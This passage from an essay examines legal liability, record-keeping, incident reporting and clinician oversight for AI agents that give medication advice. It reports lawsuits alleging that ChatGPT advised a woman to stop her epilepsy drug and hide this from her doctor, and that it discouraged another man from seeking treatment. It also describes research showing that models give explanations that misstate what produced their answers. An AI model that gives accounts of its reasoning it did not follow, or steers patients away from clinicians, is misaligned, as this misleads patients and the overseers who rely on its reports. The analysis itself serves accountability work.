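The closest case to a dosing error concerns epilepsy. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, aged 31, sued in San Francisco in October. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to cut her lamotrigine from 400 mg a day to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died around 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents are suing for negligence, product liability and wrongful death, among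 other claims. No court has decided whether the plan contributed to her death.

The alleged schedule was longer than the two-week minimum that the drug's label advises for reducing the dose in stages. The dispute may therefore be less about speed than about whether she should have stopped the drug at all, and about the alleged advice to hide her decision from the one person who could have intervened. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

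Other plaintiffs make similar claims:

- Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).
- Another man alleges that the chatbot broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).
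- The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that he had followed ChatGPT's medical advice (Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*).

Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a statement in the Nelson case calling for OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows it is safe.

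One early ruling favours plaintiffs, although it isn't about medical advice. A family sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after a teenager's suicide. The judge let most of their claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family still had to prove those claims.

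Two California statutes that took effect in January 2026 are also relevant to the hypothetical case, though neither requires the advice to be accurate. Under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that something else caused the injury or that other people share the blame. AB 489 bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

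### Does "not medical advice" protect the company?

OpenAI responded to the Winters suit by saying that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals. Many health apps carry a similar notice. A notice can help a defendant in a negligence case if it made relying on the answer unreasonable. That is plausible for a general explanation of insulin, but much less so for an app that asks for a patient's glucose, looks up her pump records and recommends 8 units, because the notice contradicts what the app does.

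Under the new EU directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. According to its recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, such as mistakes from a lack of concentration. Forgetting to mention an earlier dose could easily be such a mistake.

A specific warning is more useful than a general one. "This dose does not account for any insulin taken after 4:05 pm" would have given the patient a reason to stop and a fact to check. But software that can give this warning has already detected the missing data, so it could also withhold the dose recommendation.

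### What the record must contain

An investigator needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. For the hypothetical case, a usable record would look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 6:02:10 pm | Patient's message; app, model and prompt versions |
| 6:02:14 pm | Tool call: all boluses since 2:02 pm |
| 6:02:15 pm | Result: empty list; server's last contact with pump at 4:05 pm |
| 6:02:17 pm | Calculator call: 60 g carbohydrate, glucose 200 mg/dL (reading from 6:00 pm), insulin on board 0 |
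| 6:02:18 pm | Result: 8 units; safety rules checked, none blocked the dose |
| 6:02:21 pm | Exact text shown to the patient, recommending 8 units |
| 6:31:40 pm | Pump record arrives: 3 units at 4:30 pm |

The third row shows that the server sent the time of its last contact with the pump and that the developer's software did not use it. Without that entry, more of the blame would fall on the data supplier. The record should also include every action that a safety rule blocked, because a cluster of blocked doses can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

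Each piece of data needs two timestamps, one for when the event happened and one for when the record reached the agent. Someone who opened the pump history the next morning would see the 4:30 pm dose listed at 4:30 pm. Without the arrival time, they might conclude that the agent had the record and ignored it.

Kishore and Navaneethan recommend keeping the model version and the output for each decision. That record would not be enough here, because it would include the 8 units but not the zero that led to them. Abbasian and colleagues propose saving the patient's history with each decision, which comes closer to what is needed.

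Companies that delete their logs too early may also destroy evidence that would clear them if a patient sues. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the new directive gives patients three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

The directive's recitals also let a court presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging duty for AI in medical devices won't help patients soon, because the Council and the Parliament provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay it until August 2028, as Kishore and Navaneethan report.

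A full log is a detailed health record, so the developer has to encrypt it and restrict access. The clinic should have its own copy, since the developer may be sued over harmful advice.

### Why the model's explanation isn't evidence of the cause

Suppose the reply to the patient included "I have allowed for your active insulin." That would be false, because the calculator received a zero for active insulin. As with the dose explanations in LLM-T1D, a plausible reason may not describe what produced the answer.

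In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave two older LLMs multiple-choice questions, with sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with reasons that left out the pattern. Newer models that reason in writing before they answer have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the answers where it had used it.

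An investigator can better find the cause by replaying the case with one input changed. If the calculator returns 6.5 units when it receives 1.5 units of active insulin, and 8 when it receives zero, the omitted active insulin explains the difference. Testing the LLM's part takes more runs because its output can vary. The investigator might send it the empty list 100 times and "history incomplete" 100 times, and count how often it enters a zero in each case.

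This requires access to the same model. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Bowen Wan died. A retired model may still exist on the supplier's servers, and contracts should require the supplier to preserve it when someone reports a serious injury.

### Reporting, monitoring and stopping the system

If the hypothetical app is a medical device in the United States, its maker must report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to it. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. In the EU, makers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone died or unexpectedly became seriously ill. Hospitals in the United States also have reporting duties, but doctors' offices and patients report voluntarily. These rules don't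 cover a general chatbot that isn't a regulated device, even if it recommends a dose.

The deadlines start only when the company learns of the problem, so a developer should look for errors without waiting for complaints. Each night, a program could recalculate the previous day's doses with any records that arrived late, then list every dose that would have been different. If 10,000 users each requested four doses a day, and a record arrived late for one request in 1,000, there would be 40 cases to check each day. Many would be harmless, but a sudden rise in their number would show that a data feed had failed.

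Kishore and Navaneethan suggest re-scoring a fixed set of test cases on a schedule, and tracking performance by sensor model and patient group and after each change to the language model or prompt. They point out that neither the AI Act nor the device rules specify how to measure deterioration in a system that produces free text. Companies therefore choose their own measures, and may choose lenient ones under commercial pressure.

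Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. The developer can switch off dose advice for everyone, so it should have to do so once it finds a fault that could cause serious harm. The clinic can withdraw the app from its own patients and shouldn't have to wait for the developer to agree. The data supplier has to tell developers quickly about an outage, and the model supplier has to tell them about a faulty version. Under the EU directive, a company that still controls its software can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if a missing safety update caused it.

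Stopping an agent must itself be safe. The patient in the hypothetical case can go back to her pump's calculator. If an agent controls the pump directly, a conventional program needs to take over when the agent stops, because a patient can also die from having insulin cut off.

### Should a clinician check the advice?

The case for clinician review is partly about responsibility. A named clinician has a licence to protect, professional standards to meet and usually insurance to pay a claim. They may also know things that aren't in the software's data, such as that the patient has started running in the evenings. Kishore and Navaneethan recommend naming an accountable clinician and institution for every deployment.

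The main objection is that the clinician may not have time to check each dose. If 200 patients each requested four doses a day, their clinician would have 800 to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, while patients wait to eat. Kishore and Navaneethan themselves warn that clinicians override software less as the number of alerts grows.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A clinician who clicked "approve" on 800 doses would be in this position.

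Supporters can reply that a clinician doesn't need to review every dose, and could instead approve the settings, check a sample each week and see only unusual doses immediately. This is realistic, and Utah's acne pilot moves from full review to sampling in a similar way. But it would not have protected the patient in the hypothetical case, because eight units is an ordinary dose for her and the software would not have flagged it. A clinician who did open the case would have seen the same zero for active insulin.

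Critics of review sometimes prefer to put all the liability on the developer, because it can fix a fault for every patient at once. This gives the developer a strong reason to test its product, but it could leave the clinic with little reason to choose an agent carefully or act on complaints.

A fairer approach would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for missing data and wrong calculations, and the clinic for choosing the app and responding to reports of trouble. The clinician would answer for deciding that the app suited the patient and for the patient's settings, but not for individual doses the clinician never had a real chance to check. This requires the clinic to give the clinician paid time for those tasks and the power to turn the app off.
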